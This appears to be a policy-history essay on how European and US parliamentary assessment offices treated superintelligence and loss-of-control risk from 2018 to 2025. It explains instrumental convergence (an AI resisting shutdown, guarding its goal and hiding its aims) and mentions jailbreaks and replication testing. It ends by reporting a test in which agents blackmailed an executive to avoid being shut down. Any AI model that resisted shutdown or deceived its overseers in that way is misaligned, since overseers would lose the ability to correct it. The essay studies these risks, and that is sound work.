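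Häggström argues that superintelligence is possible. He assumes that the human mind is a physical process. The brain that evolution produced is then unlikely to be the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter, so better arrangements should exist. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer can carry out any procedure that can be spelled out mechanically, so it should be able to simulate one of these arrangements, and the program that did so would be superintelligent. Häggström admits that people could take decades or centuries to find such a program, or never find it.

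On timing, he relied on the same surveys that the French, American and British texts could have used. He added that the median estimate among the most cited researchers was a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. He also repeated a warning from the AI safety researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy against assuming that an uncertain date must be distant. De Ganay and Gillot had made that mistake a year earlier.

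### What a superintelligent machine would want

Bentley also argued that even if people could build a superintelligence, there is no evidence that it would wish to harm anyone. He expected AI systems to evolve alongside people, as crops, livestock and pets have, and pointed out that our cats and dogs aren't plotting to kill us. This comparison assumes that people would have similar control over a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. People bred dogs over many generations and could overpower them throughout.

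Häggström replied to both Pinker and Bentley with a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom. In it, engineers keep upgrading an AI that runs a paper-clip factory and aims to make as many clips as possible. One day, more or less by accident, they make it clever enough to improve itself, and it eventually turns the planet and everyone on it into paper clips. Nobody fears this exact scenario, but Häggström uses it to show that disaster does not require anyone to have bad intentions.

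The theory behind the story has two parts, which Häggström credits to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The first is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The second, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that a capable planner has reason to stay switched on, gather resources, keep its goal and hide its aims while people could still stop it, whatever that goal is. This is the basic argument for fearing loss of control. Häggström adds that such a planner would try to improve its own software and hardware.

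The least obvious of these claims is that the machine would keep its goal. Many people expect a sufficiently clever machine to notice that making paper clips is a silly purpose and choose a better one. But a machine considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge both goals by its present one, so it would keep making paper clips because that would produce more of them. The same reasoning gives it a reason to stop people from altering its goal, so they have to get the goal right before the machine becomes superintelligent. Häggström doubted that people could keep such a machine confined for more than a short time.

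The theory Häggström explained in Brussels predicts that a capable planner will protect itself even though nobody told it to, which answers Pinker's question about why anyone would program bad goals. Yet a few minutes after Häggström's explanation, Pinker said that a machine told to survive might destroy us to do so, and that the remedy was not to build such stupid systems.

A better objection, which neither Pinker nor Bentley made, is that the theory describes a machine that consistently pursues one fixed goal over long periods. Language models learn first to predict text and then to give responses that people or other programs rate highly, and it is not at all clear that this training produces a single final goal. Häggström conceded that the theory was not as certain as a mathematical theorem and might need revision. In 2018 it rested almost entirely on reasoning, but researchers have since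 been able to test parts of it on working systems, which provides better evidence than comparing machines with pets.

### Good outcomes and their conditions

Brundage thought that people had discussed the risks of AI a great deal but its long-term benefits too vaguely. In *Scaling Up Humanity* he defends "conditional optimism", the view that the result could be enormously good if humanity overcomes the technical, ethical and political difficulties of advanced AI. He describes this outcome to make the benefits more concrete and doesn't claim that it will happen.

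He starts from the idea that AI combines the competence of a person with the properties of software. Once a program can translate, millions of people can use it at the same time. In principle, people can also give a powerful AI almost any goal, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

Brundage wrote that for AI to go well, people had to solve the control problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals we want without doing damage while they learn, misunderstanding us or resisting control. He thought extreme cases, such as a system that avoids being shut down, were unlikely with the AI of 2018. Governments would also have to prevent a dangerous concentration of wealth and power, and stop developers from neglecting safety as they race each other. He also warned of countless possible malicious uses.

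He then assumes all these problems are solved and describes three benefits. AI could do tasks much faster, including scientific research that involves more information than a person can remember. It could help people cooperate. For example, software could monitor compliance with arms-control agreements by analysing encrypted data, so that no official reads it. And it could do the work people don't want to do, leaving them free for art, games, friends and children at a high standard of living.

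Häggström and Brundage largely agreed. Both thought machines might eventually perform every human task, and both put control first. Bentley disagreed with them, denying that the technology behind Brundage's leisure society was coming. Brundage acknowledged that the monitoring that could verify a weapons treaty could also support an authoritarian state of unprecedented stability, but he did not say what would decide between the two.

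Brundage avoids the habit Nordmann criticized, of starting with an "if" and later treating it as fact, but his readers could still do so. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat reports that we can be very optimistic if a series of conditions is met, but she doesn't say what they are, including the first, that AI should not escape control.

### Metzinger's fifteen recommendations

Metzinger (2018), in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, wrote the only essay that resembles the options section of a technology assessment. He wanted to move the debate into political institutions, because otherwise a small number of people in large companies and armed forces would set the values that guide AI. He identified five problem domains, added a sixth discussion of government itself, and made fifteen recommendations to the European Union:

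| Problem | What he feared | What he asked the EU to do |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Developers move AI research to countries with low safety standards | Write a European AI charter at once, start work on a global one and invest in international cooperation |
| Arms race | Weapons act so fast that giving up human control becomes rational | Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons, study how much autonomy is acceptable in defensive ones and lead diplomacy against an arms race |
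| Artificial consciousness | Machines suffer, perhaps in vast numbers of copies | Ban research that risks creating conscious machines, and fund work on machine consciousness and its ethics |
| Social cohesion | Mass unemployment, inequality and hidden steering of citizens' behaviour | Share the gains fairly, study a basic income or negative income tax, and research retraining |
| Research ethics | Companies do the leading research out of public view | Give researchers a code of conduct and train ethicists who specialise in AI |
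| Slow government | Oversight falls behind the technology | Develop institutions that can respond much faster |

Metzinger thought his first domain, the race to the bottom, was the least likely to be solved. He called the arms race the most urgent and thought it might already be too late to prevent one. He mentioned superintelligence only in passing, under research ethics, where he asked when it would be rational to abandon a line of research. One of his examples was the explosive growth of self-improving systems that are not reliably aligned with human values. He cited as a precedent the influenza researchers who voluntarily paused experiments that made viruses more dangerous, but he offered no criterion for when AI researchers should do the same.

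His own first argument can be used against the bans. If the EU forbids research on conscious machines while others allow it, the work may move elsewhere, and he describes the international agreement that would prevent this as highly unlikely. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, later noted that undue pessimism about such collective restraint can be self-fulfilling, because a country or company that expects nobody else to hold back has less reason to hold back itself.

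Metzinger's advice on policy under uncertainty drew on a paper he had written with colleagues for the Effective Altruism Foundation. It recommends expensive precautions even against improbable risks when enough is at stake, and modesty when experts disagree. This is close to Roache's position and has the same gap. Metzinger's practical proposals could work alongside those of Bentley, who wanted safety tests and certification for each critical application, driving tests for the owners of self-driving cars, and rules against news services that polarise their audiences. The two men disagreed mainly about whether anything beyond existing applications deserved attention.

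Metzinger's warning about deception deserved more notice than it got. He wrote that a system that can learn to make its actions understandable to people can in principle also learn to deceive them, so engineers must be very careful about what they reward. This applies directly to systems trained on human approval, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive.

### Four signed opinions as an assessment

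STOA had good reasons for this format. Philip Boucher, the staff member responsible for the collection, argued in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (2018) that disciplines struggle to find a common language and that none has a monopoly on wisdom. In his introduction, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted, he explains that the authors had "carte blanche" to argue in their own terms. STOA therefore avoided inventing a consensus, and members of the Parliament could read the full arguments for and against fearing AI, which GAO's summary of its 2017 forum had not provided.

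But an assessment needs someone to check and compare the evidence, and giving the essayists carte blanche left that job to readers. No editor made Bentley explain why a theorem about all possible problems should limit AI in this world. Bentley cites Häggström's 2016 book, which presents the theory of instrumental goals, but doesn't mention the theory when stating that there is no evidence of danger. Häggström explained in *Three papers on AI futurology* (2017) that his essay included reflections on what the other panellists had said, so readers get his reply to Bentley but no reply from Bentley. GAO, by contrast, had sent its draft to the forum's participants for comment.

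The foreword to the Spanish edition also misstates an estimate that Häggström cites in his essay. It gives the economic value AI would add as 30 billion dollars, but the figure in the essay is 50 trillion.

The format also doesn't show how common each view is, because STOA chose the four authors to represent different disciplines. One of the four thought superintelligence impossible, but that doesn't mean a quarter of experts did. Bentley presented himself as speaking for people who build AI, although the surveys showed that AI researchers were deeply divided. Häggström thought it odd to assume that people who are good at building AI are also good at forecasting it, since nobody claims that farmers are especially good at predicting the future of agriculture.

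The collection gave no overall verdict, so readers could choose the essay they preferred. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat warned against legislating on non-existent problems, attributed the fear of superintelligence to an ancestral inclination towards pessimism, and followed Bentley in calling the threat pure science fiction. Pinker singled out Bentley's essay on Twitter within days of publication. STOA's announcement of 11 April opened with Pinker's praise for the whole collection and his view that many hopes and fears about AI were "barely grounded in reality".

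The collection's foreword sets superintelligence aside, and Boucher's introduction reports a dispute about the risk. Häggström and Bentley each reach a judgement, but STOA did not. Boucher wrote that any single rational position would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear", which is hard to deny but doesn't help a legislator decide what to do.

### STOA's own voice

A year later, Boucher (2019) did offer a judgement in the STOA briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters*. He opens by observing that the term AI covers both self-replicating robots, which could have extreme implications for humanity "centuries from now", and tools for the early diagnosis of cancer. He calls the robots "a speculated and unlikely future" and the diagnostic tools a fact. He thinks all kinds of AI are worth discussing, but that arguments should be grounded in specific methods, contexts, timeframes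 and probabilities.

That is a sensible rule, but the passage breaks it. Boucher introduces a timeframe, "centuries", and a probability, "unlikely", without evidence for either. The collection he had overseen cited surveys in which the median researcher expected human-level AI around the middle of this century. His example was self-replicating robots, which were not the main concern of any of the four essays. Häggström's main concern was software that pursues the wrong goal and that people can no longer correct. Similar methods could be used to build a cancer diagnosis tool and a dangerous planner. Replicating robots recall the grey goo of the nanotechnology debate, which was an easier fear to dismiss. The opening of the briefing sets the distant risk aside and does not mention loss of control.

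Other European bodies were having the same argument. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Metzinger was a member, and Häggström had worked with him on some of the drafting, without success. In a newspaper article that Häggström quotes, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud". He still thought they were the best in the world, but complained that the substance on long-term risks had been destroyed and that industry was using ethical debate to buy time.

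When Boucher (2020) announced STOA's next study in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*, the Commission had just finished consulting on its AI white paper, and the Parliament had voted to launch a special committee on AI. The study, Boucher's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), covers how AI works, why it matters and what can be done about it. It places general AI in a third wave of speculative techniques, after rule-based systems and the data-driven methods then in use. GAO had used "third wave" for a kind of system that was already beginning to appear.

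Sorting AI by technique was a good way to teach legislators how it worked, and general AI was indeed speculative in 2020. This sorting was less helpful for anticipating risk, because it encouraged readers to expect general abilities only from a new kind of technique. In May 2020, a month before the study came out, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples of each. GPT-3 was a larger version of an existing data-driven method, so it belonged to the second wave.

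The label also affects which policy options look reasonable. A parliament can require tests, documentation or human review for a system that exists, while for one that may never exist it can fund research, watch for warning signs and decide in advance how to respond to them. Metzinger had asked for more than that in 2018, and he repeated his argument when he republished the essay in a Cambridge University Press handbook. Häggström's view hardened, and in a May 2025 lecture entitled *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), he told a Swedish audience that how we handle AI had become the most urgent of all such questions, ahead of climate change.

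## European assessment offices after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it was the first general-purpose AI system many legislators had tried themselves. Over the following year, governments received three public warnings about outcomes much worse than cheating in exams.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which de Ganay and Gillot had visited for their French report, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and the question of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its signatories included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT.

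On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the award with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

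These texts gave an assessor little evidence to weigh. The May statement consisted of a claim and a list of signatories, with no argument. But the signatories mattered, because the French rapporteurs had relied in 2017 on Yann LeCun's impatience with catastrophe scenarios, and the two researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him were now warning of extinction.

### Thirteen chapters on generative AI

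EPTA chose generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, as its subject for 2023. It presented *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Catalan parliament on 9 October, after the letter and the extinction statement but three weeks before the Bletchley summit. The report has an executive summary and 15 chapters, each from a body that serves one parliament.

The executive summary lists six problems with language models: they produce plausible text that may be false, nobody can see how they reach their answers, they do not learn after training, they use a lot of energy, a handful of companies own them, and they create uncertainty about copyright. The "warnings from the scientific community" it mentions are against mistaking a chatbot for a machine with humanlike intelligence. The Terminator and Skynet, the killer machines of the film series, come up only to introduce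 the topic of mass unemployment.

The count below covers the thirteen chapters from Austria to Sweden and leaves out the Swiss and British ones. It comes from reading each chapter for any reference, however worded, to human-level or superhuman machines, human extinction, AI that people cannot control, or AI used to cause large-scale damage.

| Subject | Chapters out of 13 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
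| AGI or superintelligence | 2 | France sets superintelligence aside; Catalonia denies that language models are "true AI" |
| Existential risk | 1 | Germany reports it as a public fear |
| Loss of control | 1 | Germany reports it as a public fear |
| Misuse for mass harm | 0 | Several contributors discuss smaller-scale misuse |
| The March 2023 letter | 2 | Catalonia and the European Parliament mention its request without its warning about loss of control |

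Four of the thirteen contributors appear in the table. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Greece, Japan, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden) did not mention any of the five subjects. None of the thirteen mentioned the extinction statement or assessed any of the risks.

OPECST came closest to a verdict. In two pages, it repeated its 2017 conclusion about superintelligence almost word for word and dismissed the imminence "prophesied by several media figures". But it also described how a new kind of neural network had transformed the field since 2017, and reported that the leadership of both chambers had therefore just asked it for a new study. It treated these advances as a reason to reopen the subject, but restated a conclusion that predated them. "Media figures" was also an odd description of the people behind that year's warnings, and the extinction statement made no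 claim about imminence.

The Catalan contribution, from the Catalan parliament's advisory board on science and technology (CAPCIT), deals mainly with schools. It describes the March letter as a request for a moratorium on the public release of generative AI until proper regulation was in place. The letter had in fact asked for a pause in training. That difference matters because someone who fears losing control of a system worries about what it might do inside the laboratory as well as after its release. CAPCIT also writes that Hinton left Google and warned about misinformation. He had also warned that machines might come to outsmart people and escape their control.

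CAPCIT addresses AGI under another name. It defines "true AI" as a system that does what humans do both physically and intellectually, and finds that language models fall well short because they have no bodies, reason shallowly, and lack common sense and any experience of the world. It concludes that they may be one component of true AI but not all of it. This was a defensible reading of the systems publicly available in 2023. Requiring a body is less helpful for assessing danger, since software connected to the internet can do a lot of damage without one.

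STOA, writing for the European Parliament, correctly described the letter's call for a pause but gave no reason for it. The sentence about the pause follows paragraphs on bias, privacy, copyright and jobs, so a member who knew nothing else would assume these were the reasons. STOA noted that general-purpose models might develop "unexpected capabilities beyond those intended by their producers". That could have led to an argument about loss of control, but STOA went on to discuss discrimination, toxic language, disinformation and users who trust the systems too much.

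In EPTA's 2023 report, only TAB mentioned uncontrollable AI or AI as a threat to humanity, and it did so by citing opinion polls. In a survey that the car-parts company Continental published in March 2023, a majority of Germans feared that AI could cost jobs or become uncontrollable. In a second survey, which TAB cited in a footnote, the Berlin research centre KIRA found that only a third feared job losses and that the major fears were a threat to humanity, the manipulation of public debate and widespread surveillance. TAB told legislators that many voters feared AI as a threat to humanity, but it did not help them judge whether the fear was reasonable.

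A word search could easily mislead a reader about two of the silent chapters. The Portuguese contributors António Moniz, Marta Candeias and Nuno Boavida use "AGI" throughout to mean "Artificial Generative Intelligence", or tools like ChatGPT. Their statement that it "will probably affect all mankind" appears in a paragraph about customer service. In the Dutch chapter, the Rathenau Instituut writes that members of parliament raised concerns about privacy and copyright. Its footnote to that sentence also lists the government's June 2023 answer to a member's questions about "the concerns of hundreds of tech pundits". Those questions were probably about the March letter. If so, extreme risk had come up in the Dutch parliament, but the Rathenau Instituut did not discuss it.

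### What the count can show

The contributors' themes explain much of the silence, since an office that has agreed to write about employment has no particular reason to bring up extinction. Of the thirteen contributors, four wrote only about democracy, four only about work and two only about education. Catalonia is the only one of these ten in the table. The other three (the European Parliament, France and Germany) wrote about generative AI in general, and all three appear in the table.

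The network also asked members of parliament six questions: what they first associated with generative AI, how it related to democracy, which policy areas it would affect, what it would do to jobs, whether their parliament had discussed it, and what they needed to know. Only the questions about first associations and policy areas gave members an obvious chance to raise extreme risk. Few members answered. The Austrian contributors received two replies of a possible five, the Danish and German ones drew on six members each, and Portugal and Sweden had none. The network therefore had no good way of knowing whether legislators wanted an assessment of extreme risk.

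Chapter length explains less. The French chapter is among the shortest and takes the clearest position, while the Portuguese chapter, the longest of the thirteen at eight pages, does not discuss the subject.

The count of zero for misuse depends on what qualifies as mass harm. TAB expected generative AI to help malicious actors attack computer systems, STOA noted that GPT-4 was better at giving illicit advice, and almost everyone feared a flood of disinformation. If a manipulated election qualified as mass harm, the count would rise from zero to a majority. None of the thirteen chapters discusses AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack with large-scale damage. OpenAI had already described tests related to biological and chemical weapons in its GPT-4 documentation, which STOA cites for other risks.

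### Democracy as the theme in 2024

The Norwegian Board of Technology coordinated the next joint report, EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, which the network presented in Oslo on 21 October 2024. Nineteen members and associates contributed, this time including the United States, Spain and Poland. Each covered AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and the public sector, and the democratic control and governance of AI.

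The third topic leaves much more room for extreme risk than the first two. A parliament that wants democratic control of AI has to ask who has power over the companies that build it. It should also ask whether those companies can control what they build, because a law that binds a developer achieves little if the developer cannot make its system comply. The editors focused on the first question. They took most of their principles, including the integrity of democratic processes, accountability, equality and privacy, from the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and added good governance and national sovereignty. All of these principles concern how people use AI systems that are under someone's control.

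The summary's introduction and its pages on elections do not mention superintelligence, loss of control or catastrophe. A little later the editors use the word "existential", but to describe Europe's "existential productivity challenge". They accept one of the premises behind the fear of losing control, that researchers struggle to understand current models and to predict what future ones will do. They conclude that public bodies may hesitate to build services on such models. That caution is sensible for a tax office, but it presents unpredictability as a procurement problem.

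The network's treatment of elections is a better guide to how an office might handle a harm that has not happened yet. Contributors had found individual attempts to use AI in politics but no lasting effect on any election. In April 2024 the Danish People's Party posted a fake video of the prime minister announcing that Christmas would no longer be a public holiday, and during the French presidential campaign of 2022 an AI-generated "niece" of one candidate became popular on TikTok. The contributors still argued that it was too early to call the fears exaggerated, because much AI-generated content circulates in closed groups where researchers cannot measure it. They also warned that overstating the problem could damage public trust.

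The absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety, and alarm does harm of its own. These two cautions also apply to loss of control, but EPTA applied them to disinformation, a risk with a short horizon. The editors support this focus by citing the World Economic Forum, which ranked disinformation as the world's most severe risk over the following two years. Over ten years, the Forum's respondents put environmental dangers first. An office that chooses a short horizon will find extreme AI risk less pressing before it has looked at any evidence about AI.

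Nineteen contributors had a topic under which they could have discussed loss of control. Finding out which ones did would require searching every country chapter for "loss of control", "superintelligence", "existential" and "AGI", and checking what each contributor meant by these terms.

### Why the German and Dutch offices began with present effects

In April 2023 TAB published a background paper on ChatGPT by Steffen Albrecht. The Bundestag had commissioned TAB to explain how the technology worked and identify its possible effects on different parts of society. Albrecht foresaw that students would use ChatGPT in exams, and a Hamburg student was caught doing so in May.

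TAB's chapter in EPTA's 2023 report summarises Albrecht's findings. Generative AI could draft texts for customer service, journalism, law and research, and help people with learning difficulties or those who speak different languages. It might also lead to masses of poor text, fewer creative jobs, a loss of skills and less trust in what people publish. Biased or opaque systems could make bad decisions. Albrecht also foresaw AI systems that carry out more and more tasks autonomously, and users who mistake such systems for people.

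TAB had practical reasons for not starting with extreme risks, and it did not argue that those risks were unreal. It expected generative AI to affect almost everything, because the technology works with language and social life depends on language. Most of the effects were still unknown. Members wanted to understand the algorithms and the data, keep up with developments, and learn which rules were possible. TAB thought it would have to assess the technology almost in real time, and an office under that pressure will naturally start with the systems people are already using.

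The Rathenau Instituut's chapter on work sorts the possible effects into the number of jobs, their quality and the skills they require. Its evidence was limited. In one American study, software that suggested answers to customer-service staff during calls made them more efficient, made the conversations smoother and reduced the staff's emotional strain. The institute was also contributing to the Dutch government's strategy on generative AI by examining applications and risks in relation to public values.

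The institute pointed out that public debate concentrated on job losses although there was no empirical evidence of them yet. It still used the history of earlier automation to work out which groups might suffer, and argued that they needed attention. This is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain future, and it shows that an office can discuss a harm before anyone has measured it. Like loss of control, mass unemployment caused by AI was speculative in 2023, but it was easier to assess because mechanisation had put people out of work before.

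The institute claims that its earlier studies showed left-wing parties the opportunities in automation and made right-wing parties more alert to vulnerable workers. An assessment of extreme risk could similarly show alarmed legislators how little anyone knows about the probabilities, and show dismissive ones what the warnings are based on.

### Whether extreme risk is a distraction

Within days of the March letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued forcefully that talk of extinction does harm. The letter had cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. They replied that the letter was preoccupied with hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

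The two joint reports contain a good deal of evidence that AI is already causing harm. The 2023 report describes companies that outsource the labelling of training data to firms in poorer countries that exploit their workers, and delivery platforms whose software sets schedules that are nearly impossible to keep. The 2024 report describes an Austrian employment service whose chatbot gave young adults different career advice depending on their sex. These harms have identifiable victims, and parliaments already have laws they can amend. Portugal changed its labour code in 2023 to give works councils a right to know the criteria behind algorithms that affect hiring and working conditions. A legislature can check after a few years whether such a law has worked, but it cannot do this for a law against a catastrophe that has not occurred.

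Critics also distrust the people issuing the warnings. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, and warning that a product may be powerful enough to end the world also advertises it and can draw attention away from how the company behaves today. CAPCIT reports that large companies responded to the March letter by arguing that it would be better for them to regulate themselves, and that observers saw this as a way of avoiding regulation in the United States. In 2017, De Ganay and Gillot had raised a similar suspicion about company-funded ethics initiatives.

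TAB can take on only about twelve projects per cycle, far fewer than members request. A study of superintelligence would therefore displace another project, and the people who lose out may be those with the least influence over which projects are chosen.

Others reply that the two concerns do not compete because they have common causes. The three features that STOA singled out in general-purpose models (great size, opacity and unexpected capabilities) explain why a rejected job applicant cannot learn the reason, and also why engineers cannot promise that a more capable system will stay under control. Tests before release, access for independent researchers and a duty to report incidents would therefore help with both concerns. Citizens also seem able to hold the two together, since Germans in the KIRA survey feared both surveillance and a threat to humanity.

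The weakest part of the critics' case is the objection that companies benefit from the claim. That is a good reason to have the claim checked independently, which an assessment office is well placed to do, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Bengio was a university professor when he signed, and Hinton had already left Google.

The capacity argument is much stronger, and the reply about common causes does not fully answer it. An office eventually has to choose between work such as labelling deepfakes or helping underpaid data workers and work such as testing whether models resist correction, because neither solves the other's problems. Limited capacity justifies giving extreme risk only a modest share of the work, such as one project in twelve, but does not justify ignoring it, especially as a mistake about loss of control might be impossible to correct later. There was also no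 sign in the thirteen chapters of 2023 that extreme risk had crowded out other topics, since it received only a footnote about a poll after months of headlines about extinction.

### European law and the German project on agents

Between 2016 and 2023, STOA published more than 30 pieces on AI, and it reported that its findings had informed the committees working on the EU's AI Act. In its contribution to EPTA's 2023 report, it compared several academic proposals for how the act should treat general-purpose models and left the choice to members. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted a separate risk category with continuous monitoring for systemic risks. Hacker, Engel and Mauer preferred rules for particular high-risk uses, and Engler and Renda wanted softer commitments, such as a voluntary code of conduct.

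The act that the Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024 has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is close to the first of these proposals. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lists the risks legislators had in mind, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, unintended problems of control, and models that copy themselves. STOA's contribution of the previous year had discussed none of these. The recital refers to risks that "international approaches" had identified, which suggests that they reached the act through diplomacy and expert advice more than through parliamentary technology assessment.

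A legislature has now included loss of control in its reasons for a law, so an assessment of that risk is more useful than it was in 2023. Members have to judge whether regulators are applying the category well and whether a threshold based on computing power still identifies the dangerous models. To find out whether STOA or the European Parliamentary Research Service has since published such an assessment, a researcher would have to search their publications from 2023 onwards for "systemic risk" and "control" as well as "AGI" and "superintelligence".

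In Germany the subject may come up through a more ordinary topic, AI agents. The web page announcing EPTA's generative AI report (EPTA 2023) also has an undated list of members' new projects, including a German study of the potential and risks of using AI agents. An agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's software, while a person approves few or none of the steps. Albrecht foresaw these autonomous systems in 2023.

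With AI agents, assessment offices can study part of the loss-of-control question using their normal methods. They can ask whether an agent follows its instructions, whether it stops when someone interrupts it, and whether its operators can later reconstruct what it did. Researchers can test all of this on existing systems, so TAB would not have to decide first whether superintelligence is possible.

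## United States: GAO's assessments of generative AI and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

GAO had a written request to study extreme AI risk, whereas European offices that ignored the subject could say that nobody had commissioned them to study it. On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters asked GAO for a detailed technology assessment of the harms of generative AI. In the last of their thirteen questions, they asked what is known about the dangers of more powerful AI, from injuries and deaths "up to human extinction", and how to address them (Markey and Peters 2023).

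Most of their letter concerns harms that had already occurred, such as voice-cloning scams, pornographic deepfakes and a helpline chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders. In one paragraph, the senators warned that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, launch nuclear ones, or find weaknesses in core infrastructure. They added that many researchers and industry figures had raised the possibility of an existential threat, and that more than a third of researchers in a recent poll thought AI development could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The footnotes to this paragraph mostly cite newspapers and magazines, but one also lists two preprints from that spring, one on language models that do scientific research autonomously and one on whether such models could make dangerous biology accessible to non-experts.

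GAO accepted within days, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*.

### The generative AI series

Nine days before the letter, GAO had published a short briefing on generative AI, which the senators cite only for the technology's benefits. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) warns that generative AI "could help produce new chemical warfare compounds" and may write code for more effective cyberattacks, even for attackers with little programming skill. Both warnings address what AI adds to a known danger, which is the right question about misuse, but GAO cites no study for either and does not estimate how much AI would add. The briefing closes with questions for policymakers about guidelines, training methods, the workforce and privacy, none of which mentions weapons or cyberattacks.

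GAO's only comment on whether machines might come to match people was that generative AI systems "are not cognitive and lack human judgment". The spotlight does not contain the terms "AGI", "general intelligence", "superintelligence", "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic" or "loss of control".

GAO answered the senators with a series of reports. It began with three questions, listed in EPTA's *Generative AI Technology Assessment*, an entry in the European network's list of projects: which technologies make generative AI possible, what companies consider when they develop and deploy it, and how they handle training data. In its June 2024 report, GAO explained the technology and its commercial uses and concluded that the benefits and risks were "still unclear for many applications".

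The October 2024 report, on training and deployment, is the most useful of the series on extreme risk. GAO interviewed eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and read their documentation. It chose them because they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. In one sentence, GAO reports that several of them said their red teams, the people who attack a model to find its flaws, test for "autonomous replication" and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

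Autonomous replication means a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. It matters for loss of control because people cannot easily switch off a system that has copies elsewhere. GAO did not define the term or explain why a company would test for it, so a legislator might take it for an ordinary software fault. GAO noted that an October 2023 presidential order had identified the same areas of risk.

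GAO also stated that it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices" and that perhaps nobody fully knows how well they work. Readers therefore learn that companies look for dangerous abilities but not what they found, although OpenAI had published some of its results with GPT-4 in 2023. GAO also lists instructions for making weapons among the outputs that could have significant consequences, and describes a user who gets a model to explain bomb-making by asking for a story about it. Experts told GAO that attacks like this require no advanced programming knowledge. The report also omits the terms that were missing from the 2023 spotlight.

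In April 2025 GAO published *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, whose part on harm to people was the natural place to answer the senators' last question. In its summary, GAO highlights five risks, including unsafe systems, which may give people false information or enable "malicious behavior". GAO adds that generative AI may create or raise risks to national security. It says definitive statements about the five risks are hard to make because the technology is changing quickly and developers keep some key technical information private. For human effects, GAO offers three options: maintain current efforts, encourage the use of existing frameworks for managing AI risk, or share best practices and set standards. It warns that internal testing and independent review may be "insufficient, costly, and time-consuming".

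The summary contains none of the words listed above, so a member who read only the summary would not learn that anyone had asked about extinction. A search for the same words in the chapter on human effects would show whether staff answered the question in the body of the assessment.

The next report, in July 2025, covered the government's use of generative AI. GAO found that AI uses of all kinds at eleven agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The table compares the senators' questions with the published work.

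| What the senators asked about | What GAO did |
|---|---|
| How developers document training data and test models | GAO described common practices in October 2024 without judging them |
| Poisoned training data, leaks of private data, and prompts that defeat safeguards | GAO described the attacks and the defences in October 2024 |
| Whether commercial pressure shortens testing before release | GAO did not take this up in October 2024, when it described the testing |
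| Energy, water and other environmental effects | GAO gave them half of the April 2025 assessment, with policy options |
| Federal agencies' use of generative AI | GAO gave it a whole report in July 2025 |
| Risks of injury and death, up to human extinction | GAO gave them no report of their own, and its April 2025 summary does not mention extinction |

The requesters do not seem to have objected. In *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), published by his office, Markey praises the April assessment for confirming AI's harm to the climate and communities, and urges colleagues to pass his bill on AI's environmental impacts. He does not mention weapons, catastrophe or extinction.

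### Agents, jailbreaks and competitiveness

GAO came closest to discussing loss of control in a briefing with no named requester, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), published on 10 September. The briefing is about AI agents, which GAO describes as systems that make and adjust plans when the user has not specified the steps. Under "Unintended consequences and oversight", GAO writes that an agent could misread its user's goal or act unethically to reach it, and that without enough oversight nobody might notice. The evidence given is a single test in which agents resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

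This is the argument Häggström had explained in Brussels, that a capable planner has reason to stay switched on, now supported by an experiment. GAO does not name the experiment, but it is probably one that Anthropic published in mid-2025, in which models handling email at an invented company threatened to expose an executive who was about to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so it is good evidence that models can behave like this but not of how often they would in ordinary use. GAO reports the result without the set-up, so readers of the spotlight cannot tell how limited the evidence is.

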